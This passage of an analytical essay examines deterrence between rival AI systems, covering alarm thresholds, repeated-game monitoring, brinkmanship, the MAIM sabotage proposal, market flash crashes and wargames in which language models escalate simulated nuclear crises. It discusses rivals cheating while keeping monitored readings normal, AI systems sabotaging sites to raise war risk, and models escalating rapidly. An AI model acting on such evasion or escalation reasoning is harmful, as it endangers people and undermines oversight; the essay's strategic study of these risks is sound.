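| 3 minutes | 42% | 99% | 0.2% |
| 1 minute | 75% | over 99.9% | 38% |

With nine minutes to decide, the risk over a whole crisis is close to Wallace and colleagues' figure. These percentages overstate the risk of war, because leaders can decline to launch while an alarm is unexplained. Marsh also objected that Sennott and Crissey had counted every Missile Display Conference as a false alarm. NORAD also called these conferences to examine real launches, including Soviet tests, and they had become more frequent partly because NORAD's sensors had grown more sensitive. Marsh still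 found accidental war significantly more likely under launch on warning than under a policy of waiting for better evidence.

The comparison between the last two columns is more useful than the percentages themselves. With three minutes to decide, resolving alarms ten times faster reduces the chance that one of them is still unresolved at the deadline from near certainty to 0.2 per cent. This lowers calendar risk as well as decision risk, because the geese and the faulty chips trigger alarms as often as before but the system identifies them in time. The first term of the conversion formula omits this benefit, so the formula can overstate the risk for a system with good sensors.

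Faster analysis can't speed up the arrival of evidence. If half of the average 3.5-minute alarm is spent waiting for radar to detect the object, making the analysis ten times faster cuts the average to 1.9 minutes. The chance that one alarm lasts beyond a three-minute deadline falls from 42 to 21 per cent, and making the analysis 100 times faster lowers it only to 18 per cent. Separate sensors that report early would help more than better analysis.

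The benefit of faster thinking also disappears if attacks speed up by the same factor, because the risk from each alarm depends only on the ratio of decision time to resolution time. An AI system that takes 21 seconds to resolve an alarm and has two minutes to decide faces the same risk per alarm as people who take 3.5 minutes and have 20. If alarms also come ten times as often, its yearly risk is ten times as high.

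A system that can gather and check more evidence in the same number of minutes can also reduce two errors at once: launching when there is no attack and failing to launch when there is one. Marsh argued that reducing either error increases the other, which is true when the evidence is fixed. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, finds this trade-off in current American doctrine for regional missile warning, which accepts possible false warnings in return for more time to alert forces.

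### Whether AI gives leaders more time or less

The decision time for nuclear weapons has a physical limit. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, American planners allowed 30 minutes to respond to a missile attack, of which the launch would take at least five. That left at most 25 minutes to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president and make the decision.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that AI is shrinking the time leaders have to respond to an attack. Hypersonic gliders use AI-enabled navigation to steer around sensors and defences, so the other side detects them later and may have less than ten minutes to respond. Leaders under that pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped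 them.

Late radar detection of a glider may reduce warning time less than it seems to, because satellites can still detect the heat of the rocket that launches it. The late detection mainly delays confirmation of the attack and its target. But a government that insists on radar confirmation would lose most of its time to decide.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes ways AI could give decision-makers more time. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect a failing sensor. This last kind of tool might have caught the hardware faults of June 1980 before anyone called a conference. Agahi also warns that software can identify a launch correctly and still lack the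 political context needed to assess whether it is a threat.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds plausible arguments on both sides and little evidence to decide between them. Faster detection could leave more time for careful thought. But faster conventional warfare could make governments fear losing before they had time to decide, and push them towards launch on warning or towards giving commanders advance permission to fire. Developers would also have to train warning systems on simulated attacks, because there is no large collection of real ones. Horowitz expects governments to take fewer risks with AI when they are more confident that their forces would survive a first strike.

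Human leaders seem to lose more time than they gain. If AI saved them five of the 25 minutes but a glider cut the 25 to nine, they would lose 16 minutes and get back only five. An AI decision-maker would be in a better position, because in nine minutes Opus 5 could write about 21,000 words of analysis at its standard speed, slightly more than Thompson's figure for everything a person produces in a day.

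An attack through a computer network might leave an AI system two seconds to respond, enough for about 80 words of reasoning. Even at that speed, the system would have little chance of recognising a false alarm.

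## Whether faster moves make misreading more dangerous

The conversion formula includes an error rate for each decision, which speed may change. Even in quiet periods, each side has to judge whether the other is respecting the usual limits or secretly breaking them, for example by planting attack code in its rival's networks. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring, because each side sees only noisy signs of what the other does.

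With perfect monitoring, faster moves would help deterrence because a side that broke a limit would have less time to benefit before its rival could respond. If moves took a second rather than a day, its advantage would last only a second. Faster moves can have the opposite effect when the signs of what a rival is doing are noisy.

### Copycats and false signals

Suppose two systems, A and B, each raid their rival if it seemed to raid in the last round, and otherwise hold back. As long as every signal is correct, neither raids. Then A mistakes a harmless software update by B for a raid. A raids in the next round, B hits back in the round after, and they keep taking turns indefinitely. After a second false signal, both raid in every round.

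Forgiveness can break the chain. If each side ignores a suspected raid with probability f, the average number of reprisals after one false signal is

(1 − f) / f.

That is nine reprisals if f is 10 per cent and three if f is 25 per cent. Shorter chains help deterrence last, because any reprisal could grow into a large attack. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, a single false signal leads to a large attack about 8 per cent of the time when f is 10 per cent and about 3 per cent when f is 25 per cent.

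Forgiveness also lets some deliberate raids go unpunished. If a raid gains the raider 3 and its victim loses 4, a side that forgives more than a quarter of raids makes raiding worthwhile. These two rivals therefore cannot get the average chain below three reprisals without inviting real attacks. Better sensors would make false signals rarer, but each one that still occurred would start a chain of the same average length.

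### Why shorter turns can undermine restraint

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) models how speed affects cooperation between two partners who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Cheating benefits the cheater more in the short run. Neither partner sees the other's choice, but both see random events whose average frequency depends on what they chose. The analysis covers strategies that treat the partners alike, so when events suggest cheating, the punishment is a breakdown in cooperation that hurts both. For rivals in a standoff, cooperation corresponds to restraint and a breakdown to a spell of raids and reprisals.

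Some breakdowns will be mistakes, and their cost depends on how well the signal separates restraint from cheating. Let p be the chance of a breakdown in a period when both sides hold back, and q the chance when one cheats. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, derive the cost for a closely related game:

cost of mistaken breakdowns per period = gain from cheating × p / (q − p).

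For example, suppose p is 10 per cent, q is 40 per cent and cheating gains 3. Cheating raises the chance of a breakdown by 30 percentage points, so the loss from a breakdown must be at least 10 to deter it. At that minimum, two restrained rivals each lose an average of 1 per period, because they still have a breakdown in one period out of ten.

Pearce and colleagues separated three changes that can all look like "more frequent interaction": a lower interest rate, which means that each side cares more about the future; a shorter period before either side can change its action; and a shorter delay before both sides receive the information that has built up. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but shorter periods and faster reports always make it harder when the interest rate is already low.

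The numbers above show why faster reports can hurt. Suppose the two sides receive their signals in batches, once every three periods, and break off cooperation only if all three signals are bad. This happens in 1 of every 1,000 batches if both sides show restraint, and in 4 of every 1,000 if one side cheats in one of the three periods. To deter cheating, the loss from a breakdown now has to be 1,000, but mistaken breakdowns are so rare that the average loss from them is 1 per batch, which per period is a third of what it was before. One threat covers all three periods, whereas separate reports would need a separate threat for each period, with its own false alarms. The interest rate has to be low, because only patient rivals value future cooperation enough for a breakdown to be that large a loss.

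However, a breakdown with a loss of 1,000 may be a war. The partners do better on average by replacing frequent small punishments with rare enormous ones, but this is a poor strategy if the aim is to make a standoff last.

Shorter action periods can do even more damage. In an earlier version of the paper, Pearce and colleagues found that shortening the periods, with a report at the end of each, can "destroy all incentives for cooperation". Whether this happens depends on the kind of signal.

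Some signals are reassuring. Suppose evidence of restraint, such as a clean surprise inspection, turns up four times a year on average if a rival is holding back and once a year if it is cheating. A period without such evidence is then the warning sign.

| Length of period | No good news, rival restrained | No good news, rival cheating | Cost of mistaken breakdowns, as a multiple of the gain from cheating |
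|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2% | 37% | 0.05 |
| One month | 72% | 92% | 3.5 |
| One day | 98.9% | 99.7% | 121 |

Although a year without good news is strong evidence that a rival is cheating, a single day without it is almost no evidence. Rivals that reacted to every such day would fight so often that they would gain little from restraint.

Deterrence works better when the rivals watch for bad news. If suspicious intrusions turn up once a year from a restrained rival and four times a year from a cheating one, an intrusion is four times as likely under cheating, however short the period. The loss from mistaken breakdowns is then about a third of the gain from cheating. Year-long periods would still be better, because the rivals could wait for three intrusions in the same year before reacting, which would cut the loss to about an eighth of the gain. In very short periods, two intrusions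 almost never fall in the same period, so each side has to react to the first.

Fudenberg and Levine extended the analysis to readings that add up many small events, such as the total traffic on a network. If cheating makes the reading more erratic, nearly full cooperation can survive however short the periods are, because an extreme reading is then very strong evidence of cheating. If cheating makes the reading steadier, partial cooperation can survive if the difference is large enough. But if cheating shifts only the average without changing the scatter, cooperation collapses as the periods shrink. Fudenberg and Levine call this last case a "knife-edge", since even a small effect on the scatter can change the result. The collapse is therefore less worrying as a general prediction, but a rival that knew which measurements its opponent relied on would try to keep their scatter normal while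 cheating.

Rivals might also avoid the problem by changing the punishment. Fudenberg and Levine note that when both players are long-lived, a punishment can be a transfer, which hurts one player and compensates the other. An AI system under suspicion might hand over some computing power instead of suffering a raid. A mistaken transfer destroys nothing, but this approach works only if the signals show which side probably cheated and the suspect agrees to the transfer.

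### Where to set the alarm

Suppose a system measures its rival's activity once a day and raises an alarm when the reading passes a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more cheating. Ordinary readings scatter around an average, and cheating raises the reading by three standard deviations (three times the typical scatter). If the threshold gives one false alarm per 100 ordinary readings, the system detects cheating about 75 per cent of the time.

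Now suppose it looks every hour. To keep false alarms at one every 100 days, it has to raise its threshold until only one look in 2,400 gives a false alarm. If cheating still raises each reading by three standard deviations, the chance of detecting it on any one look falls to about 37 per cent. The chance of detecting it over a whole day depends on where the extra readings come from.

| Looks | False alarms | Detection per look | Detection over a day |
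|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | One in 100 days | 75% | 75% |
| 24 a day, each with as much evidence as a daily look | One in 100 days | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| 24 a day, sharing one day's evidence | One in 100 days | 0.3% | 7% |

In the last row, the system splits the same evidence into 24 parts and judges each one separately. If it lowered the threshold until it again caught 75 per cent of cheating at each look, 52 per cent of looks would produce a false alarm, or more than 12 a day. Each look would be 52 times as likely to produce a false alarm as a daily look, and the system would look 24 times as often.

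The second row applies if information speeds up along with moves. Two systems that watched each other through network sensors might gather as much evidence in an hour as slower rivals gather in a day. If they kept the original threshold, only the unit of time would change, and the conversion formula already covers that case. Evidence about chip deliveries, power stations and new buildings would not speed up in the same way.

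A fast system does not have to judge each slice of evidence separately. It could think every second but collect evidence for a day before acting on it, like the partners who receive their reports in batches. Waiting is safe only if the system can survive whatever its rival might do in the meantime.

These models also have two limits. First, in the versions described here, both sides see the same signals, so each knows when the other has reason to retaliate. If only A's sensors show the false raid, B will see A's reprisal as an unprovoked attack. Second, both sides survive every punishment and keep playing, whereas a large attack ends the standoff. The models are therefore a better guide to how often skirmishes and crises begin than to whether one ends in a large attack.

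### Taking risks on purpose

Rivals can create danger deliberately as well as by misreading each other. A threat to start a mutually disastrous war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a side takes a step that might lead to war without fully controlling whether it does. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* describes his analogy of two mountaineers who share a rope. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move towards a crumbling edge, where both might fall by accident, until the other gives way.

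This tactic is called brinkmanship. Suppose a disputed network is worth 10 to one system and 20 to the other, and each would lose 1,000 in a large attack. The first system should back down if the chance of a large attack exceeds 1 per cent, while the second will accept a chance of up to 2 per cent. A risk between 1 and 2 per cent should therefore make the first system back down while remaining acceptable to the second. In the 2023 version of their paper, Dixit and colleagues explain that a side should pick the smallest threat that works because any threat might go wrong.

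In practice, it may be impossible to set the risk so precisely. *We Haven't Got But One More Day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) models the Cuban missile crisis as a contest in which both sides lost control of the risk. The modelled chance of nuclear war over the thirteen days reached 60 per cent, higher than even Kennedy's estimate. The inputs came from historical accounts, so the figure adds little independent evidence about how close the war was. The model is more useful as a warning that two sides can each take a tolerable step and together create a risk that neither would have chosen.

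Schelling thought that raising the risk of a larger war was a main consequence of limited war and perhaps a main reason to fight one, as quoted in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025). An AI system might therefore sabotage a minor site more to raise that risk than to do damage.

Fast thinking could make each of these contests safer. If keeping forces on alert carried a 0.1 per cent chance of a large attack every hour, two governments that took 13 days to settle a dispute would face a 27 per cent risk, while two AI systems that settled it in three hours would face a 0.3 per cent risk. But the systems might then start many more disputes, because each one would seem to carry so little risk.

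Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, argued that a change in the background risk can leave the total risk the same, because rivals change their behaviour to offset it. In the example of the disputed network, the second system needs a total risk of just over 1 per cent to win. If accidents already account for 0.2 per cent, it has to add about 0.8 per cent by provocation. If new automated weapons raise the accident risk to 0.6 per cent, it has to add only about 0.4 per cent, and the total stays the same. By the same reasoning, a safety measure that removed the accidents would lead it to provoke more.

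Exact neutrality, meaning that faster and more error-prone systems would not shorten a standoff and better safeguards would not lengthen it, seems too strong a claim. It requires the rivals to know the background risk. If the second system still believes that accidents contribute 0.2 per cent when they contribute 0.6 per cent, it will create a total risk of 1.4 per cent. The rivals also cannot reduce provocation below zero, so once accidents alone contribute more than 2 per cent, they can keep the risk tolerable only by avoiding the dispute. And a false alarm on a quiet day involves no provocation to reduce. Neutrality is most plausible for familiar dangers during deliberate confrontations, and much less so for new AI systems whose failure rates nobody has measured.

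The amount of force can change as well as the amount of risk. In a model by Powell, a challenger can use more military power only by running more risk. It uses less power when the defender is likely to be the more determined side.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Noisy signals and deliberate risk both matter in the best-known proposal for deterrence over AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to destroying data centres. The threat is meant to discourage states from making the bid.

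Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM threatens an attack before the rival has done any harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to compare the incentives. If a first strike has a 10 per cent chance of disarming a nuclear rival and failure means a loss of 1,000, striking is justified only if success is worth at least 9,000. Waiting is safe as long as retaliation is credible. But waiting is dangerous in the model's race for human-level AI, because the loser cannot retaliate and also suffers the disaster if the winner loses control of its AI.

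A state that is afraid to wait has to act on whatever evidence it has. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that this evidence will be too poor to rely on. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence. Or it might miss a new design that needed few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost far less to develop than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other will attack on suspicion, and so has a reason to attack first.

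The alarm example shows how hard it would be to choose an alarm threshold. Suppose that one look in 1,000 coincides with a real bid for superintelligence. If one look in 100 gives a false alarm, 93 per cent of alarms are false. If the false alarm rate is cut to one in 2,400, that share falls to 53 per cent, but each look misses nearly two thirds of real bids. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether rivals would see the decisive moment coming at all. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety research organisation MIRI, calls the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an earlier warning, made with two RAND colleagues, of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

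Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, and that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage even if no one had named the policy. They argue that MAIM would make this less dangerous by adding agreed warnings, small first steps and inspections. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

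The race does create most of the ambiguity, but the power grid example is less convincing because it involves a different kind. A rival may not know how the United States would respond to a blackout, but the United States would know that the power was out. Under MAIM, a state might be unsure whether the event it had threatened to punish was happening at all. Keeping the threat vague can deter rivals, but it doesn't reduce false alarms.

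The small first steps are a better answer, because both sides can survive a false alarm if the first response to a warning sign is a complaint or a minor cyberattack. The repeated-game models also apply best in that setting. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that gradual escalation could show a rival where the red lines are. But a series of reprisals can also escalate until one side destroys most of the other's data centres, which would be a deterrence failure.

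The time available for small steps depends on how quickly AI could improve itself. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They say that in most projections it would take months to years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, a critic they mention, thinks it could take only days or weeks. If a state checked once a month, and each check independently had a 37 per cent chance of detecting a real recursion, it would have a 99.6 per cent chance of noticing one that lasted a year. A two-week recursion might be over before the next check.

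Checking more often would not necessarily solve this problem. Hendrycks and Khoja propose AI-assisted inspections of data centres, where a clean inspection is evidence of compliance. Fudenberg and Levine's result suggests that states should review such evidence on a fixed schedule, because reacting to every hour without a clean inspection would cause constant false alarms. Sensors that directly detected forbidden activity would be better suited to fast responses.

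Nalebuff's argument also applies to the measures Delaney lists for making sabotage less dangerous, such as building data centres far from cities and military bases so that attacks kill fewer people. If sabotage did less harm, states might sabotage each other more freely, which would undo some of the safety gain.

Delaney estimates a 25 per cent chance that sabotage or the threat of it delays AI development by at least six months. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it then uses sabotage effectively, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. Delaney treats the arrangement's survival for years as a separate question that depends on verification. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold only for some years, until states can build something more stable.

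Mazarr prefers to make sabotage less tempting. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment would justify a war. He wants both countries to promise restraint, spread out and protect their AI infrastructure, and keep the ability to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience and want to avoid slowing American AI.

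Hiding and scattering data centres makes them harder to destroy but also harder to watch, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy protection as a drastic escalation. Still, a state that could survive its rival's success would not need to act on the first ambiguous sign. It could set its alarm to go off falsely only once in 2,400 looks and accept more missed detections. That resilience seems worth some loss of visibility, unless a superintelligent rival could destroy every means of retaliation at once.

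## What fast automated systems have done in markets and exercises

The longest record of rival machines acting faster than people comes from stock markets, where trading firms run programs that buy and sell against each other within thousandths of a second. Most of the programs' mistakes cost only money. Unlike nuclear wars, these mistakes happen often enough to be counted.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

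On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American share and futures trading.

Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled markets that day. By 2:30 p.m., the buy orders waiting for the E-Mini, a heavily traded contract on the future level of share prices, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and it finished in 20 minutes. When the same company had made a similar sale earlier, partly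 by hand and with attention to price, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency trading firms probably bought the first contracts, then sold many of them a few minutes later to avoid holding too many. Their selling raised trading volume, so the sell program sped up. In the worst 14 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly back and forth among themselves, and bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9 per cent rule, the program had to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to that trading alone. Waiting buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

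At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price soon began to rise, although the sell program kept running until 2:51.

The pause in E-Mini trading applied to everyone and calmed that market, but separate pauses by firms trading shares made things worse. Many firms' programs stopped trading a share when its price moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together they removed many of the buyers. Some shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000 because the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. Rival AI systems could have a similar problem if one cut its network links as a precaution and the other mistook the silence for the start of an attack.

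The cause of the crash is disputed. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) describes a rival analysis by the data company Nanex, which blamed delayed price data and a flood of quotes. Nanex argued that the sell program had only met existing demand and had made most of its sales after the market hit bottom. Analysts with detailed trading data could not agree on what started a crash lasting minutes, so two hostile systems with partial records may also reach different conclusions about who started a skirmish.

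### An accident at Knight Capital

Most of the programs in the flash crash worked as designed. The trading firm Knight Capital, by contrast, had a simple accident on 1 August 2012, which the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces to a software update that missed one server.

A technician had copied new code to only seven of Knight Capital's eight order-routing servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, and the eighth server still contained that function. Knight had stopped using it in 2003, and in 2005 had moved the counter that stopped it when an order was complete. When the market opened, the old function started up and kept sending orders after they were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

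Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to anything that could stop the trading. Staff then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too. A year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after using test data in live trading, and its fixes addressed only that problem. This fits Sagan's view that organisations learn too little from near misses.

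A botched software update like Knight's is mostly calendar risk in the conversion to AI time, because faster trading does not make updates more frequent. But speed greatly increased the damage from Knight's update, and the conversion formula leaves out that effect, so it could understate the danger from accidents. Knight's error also lasted longer than the 30 minutes American planners allowed for responding to a missile attack. A rival hit by an equally long and intense cyberattack would have had to decide whether to retaliate well before the attacker's own engineers understood what was happening.

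### Counting ultrafast price events

Much smaller disturbances are far more common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argued that markets behave differently once events become too fast for people to intervene. They found 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes between January 2006 and February 2011, according to Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us*. In each one, a share price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 per cent in under 1.5 seconds.

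Johnson and colleagues attributed the events to crowding. In their model, each trader chooses among strategies based on the last *m* price movements, and there are 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are 16 strategies, and 1,000 programs average about 62 to a strategy, so large groups buy or sell at once. If *m* is 10, there are 2,048 strategies and little crowding. In a crowded market, price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders, so 100 times as many traders would make the swings 100 times as large. Without crowding, the swings grow with the square root of the number of traders, so the same increase would make them only ten times as large.

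Johnson suggested that the same idea could apply to cyber-warfare, according to a university press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013). The idea seems most relevant to a standoff in which each side runs thousands of copies of one AI model. A system that can reason about a wide range of evidence would be less like the simple traders in the market model.

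The main criticism of the count is that its definition covers any sharp price jump, whatever the cause. Golub and colleagues applied the same definition to four volatile months and traced 68 per cent of 5,140 events to a type of order that trades on one exchange without first searching the others for a better price. They blamed the market rules that allowed this. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, studied 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. A single order, which a human trader could have placed, moved the price by at least 0.5 per cent in about 60 per cent of these events and by enough to pass the 0.8 per cent threshold in more than 40 per cent.

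Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, reached a similar conclusion from newer and more precise data. They think most events come from brief shortages of waiting orders, not from programs reacting to each other. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, which is a sign that few orders were waiting.

The critics seem to be right about the cause, so the count of 18,520 price jumps overstates how often feedback between trading machines causes one. But if feedback caused only the 40 per cent of jumps without one dominant order, Johnson and colleagues' data would still contain nearly six feedback-driven jumps per trading day.

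### What trading halts have achieved

After the flash crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a five-minute pause for any covered share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013 they replaced this with "limit up-limit down" rules, which block trades outside a moving price band and pause trading if the price stays at its edge. Separate rules can halt the whole market, and did so on four days in March 2020.

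Many of the trading pauses in single shares turned out to be unnecessary. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that these pauses became more than 75 per cent less frequent after a change in how the rules set a share's first reference price of the day. An unnecessary pause delays traders by a few minutes, but it could do much more harm to an AI system in a standoff if its rival used the time to attack.

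The evidence that halts make markets safer is mixed. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, credited its five-second pause with giving traders time to respond, and urged regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere. The timing of the recovery supports this, although one recovery is not enough to establish what would have happened without the pause. Braun and colleagues cite research finding that regulation had only limited success in reducing the risks of sudden price movements. Small jumps continued, because a rule designed for 10 per cent moves does not prevent a move of 0.8 per cent.

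### A failure rate per trading day

These counts can be turned into daily rates by dividing by the number of trading days, about 252 a year.

| Event | Count | Period | Average per trading day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrafast events, many American shares | 18,520 | January 2006 to February 2011 | 14 |
| Ultrafast events, 100 heavily traded shares | 526 | 2014 | 2.1 |
| Ultrafast events, 100 heavily traded shares | 1,461 | 2021 | 5.8 |
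| Flash crash across the whole market | 1 | January 2006 to February 2011 | 0.0008 |

The events were heavily clustered, which the averages don't show. Henrichs and colleagues counted 33 events on one day in 2014, which would be practically impossible if events were independent and averaged 2.1 a day. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, nearly all of them in American Airlines shares, as traders who had bet against certain companies rushed to buy back those companies' shares.

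The implied lifetime of a standoff depends almost entirely on which of these events resemble a deterrence failure. If every ultrafast event counts, the mean lifetime is about 27 minutes of trading. If only the flash crash counts, it is about five years, though a single crash is consistent with a true mean anywhere from 11 months to 200 years. If only an event that permanently closed the market counts, there were no failures.

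The thousands of events that ended harmlessly do little to narrow the last estimate. With no permanent closure in 18,520 events, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of one is about one in 6,000 per event. At 3,600 events a year, that gives an upper limit of 0.6 closures a year, the same as for any five-year record without a closure, however many events it includes. We therefore cannot infer that large failures are rare from frequent small incidents, unless we have separate evidence about how small incidents grow.

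Markets recover partly because many disturbances are brief. Braun and colleagues found that a quarter of ultrafast events almost reversed after a single trade. However, about 30 per cent recovered less than a fifth of the price change over the next 100 trades, and trading continued at the new price. Markets also recover because losses usually fall on a few firms, and other traders have a reason to buy when shares become too cheap.

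Outsiders can also undo some of the damage. After the flash crash, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 p.m., but let stand a trade at half the earlier price. According to MarketWatch's summary, uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled made some firms less willing to trade. A power to reverse mistakes therefore works better when everyone knows the rules in advance.

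### RAND's wargame

Military exercises resemble a standoff more than markets do, but there are far fewer of them. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND describe a wargame about a conventional conflict fought by both people and autonomous systems. The human players could choose how autonomously their systems operated.

Players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This resembles Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance." The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

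The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, plausibly because killing a crew is more likely to bring retaliation than destroying a drone. Two AI systems with no crews at risk would lack that source of deterrence. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict, which would make accidental escalation harder to stop. That expectation dates from 2020, before modern language models, and may no longer hold.

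One game is too few to estimate a failure rate. Escalation in one game out of one is consistent with a true chance of escalation from about 3 to 100 per cent. The result also depends on how the designers expected autonomous systems to behave, and players know that nobody will die. RAND called its report exploratory and recommended more games with different scenarios. Simulated crises between language models are much easier to repeat.

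### Whether the analogy holds

Several of the problems in markets have little to do with money. Programs can amplify each other's reactions, copies of a program can make the same mistake at once, and engineers can make a fault worse while trying to fix it. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that several writers predict "flash wars" between military AI systems, though it criticises research on AI and war for paying more attention to such risks than to how AI could help states bargain.

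There are also good reasons to expect fewer incidents in a standoff than in markets. The 2010 sell program ignored prices, whereas a capable AI system could try to find out why they were falling. Trading firms accept frequent small errors because each one costs little, and they compete to act a fraction of a second before their rivals. Two systems that could destroy each other would have more reason to be careful, and less reason to hurry if both could still retaliate after an attack.

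An incident between rival AI systems could have much worse consequences, though. The Chicago exchange did not need the traders' consent to stop them, and the other exchanges could cancel trades afterwards. There may be no authority that could do either to two rival AI systems. Governments might be able to stop both if they controlled the systems' electricity and networks, but probably not if the systems could threaten the governments too. Nobody can undo an attack that has destroyed a data centre or released stolen secrets.

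The rivals could agree to halt all operations against each other for a fixed time after a shared alarm. This would give them some of the benefit of the five-second stop, but each would have to trust the other to halt as well. An AI system that stopped alone could lose its ability to retaliate, which is a more serious loss than the profit a trader may miss by stopping alone.

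## Measuring how AI models behave in simulated crises

Language models can play out a simulated nuclear crisis against each other without human players, so researchers can repeat it and count how often it ends badly. These counts are the closest thing to a measured failure rate for deterrence between AI systems, but they depend heavily on the rules of each game.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the best-known study of AI models in simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

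In each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its rival's next move, and then chooses a signal to send about what it intends to do and an action to take. The signal need not match the action, so a model can bluff. Both sides move at the same time, without seeing the other's current signal or action.

The actions come from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight are concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their starting positions. Of the 21 options above these, 11 are non-nuclear, from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and ten are nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration to attacking the rival's capital and cities.

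The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. A model that held back while its rival escalated would therefore tend to lose.

### How long the games lasted

When each model played a copy of itself, the Claude game lasted 7 turns, the Gemini game 9, and the GPT-5.2 game the full 40. (One of Payne's footnotes quotes turn 16 of the Gemini game, so the 9 may be an error.) The two copies of Claude found each other's threats credible, and both escalated quickly instead of backing down. The two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond the first nuclear rung, even though one was slowly losing territory.

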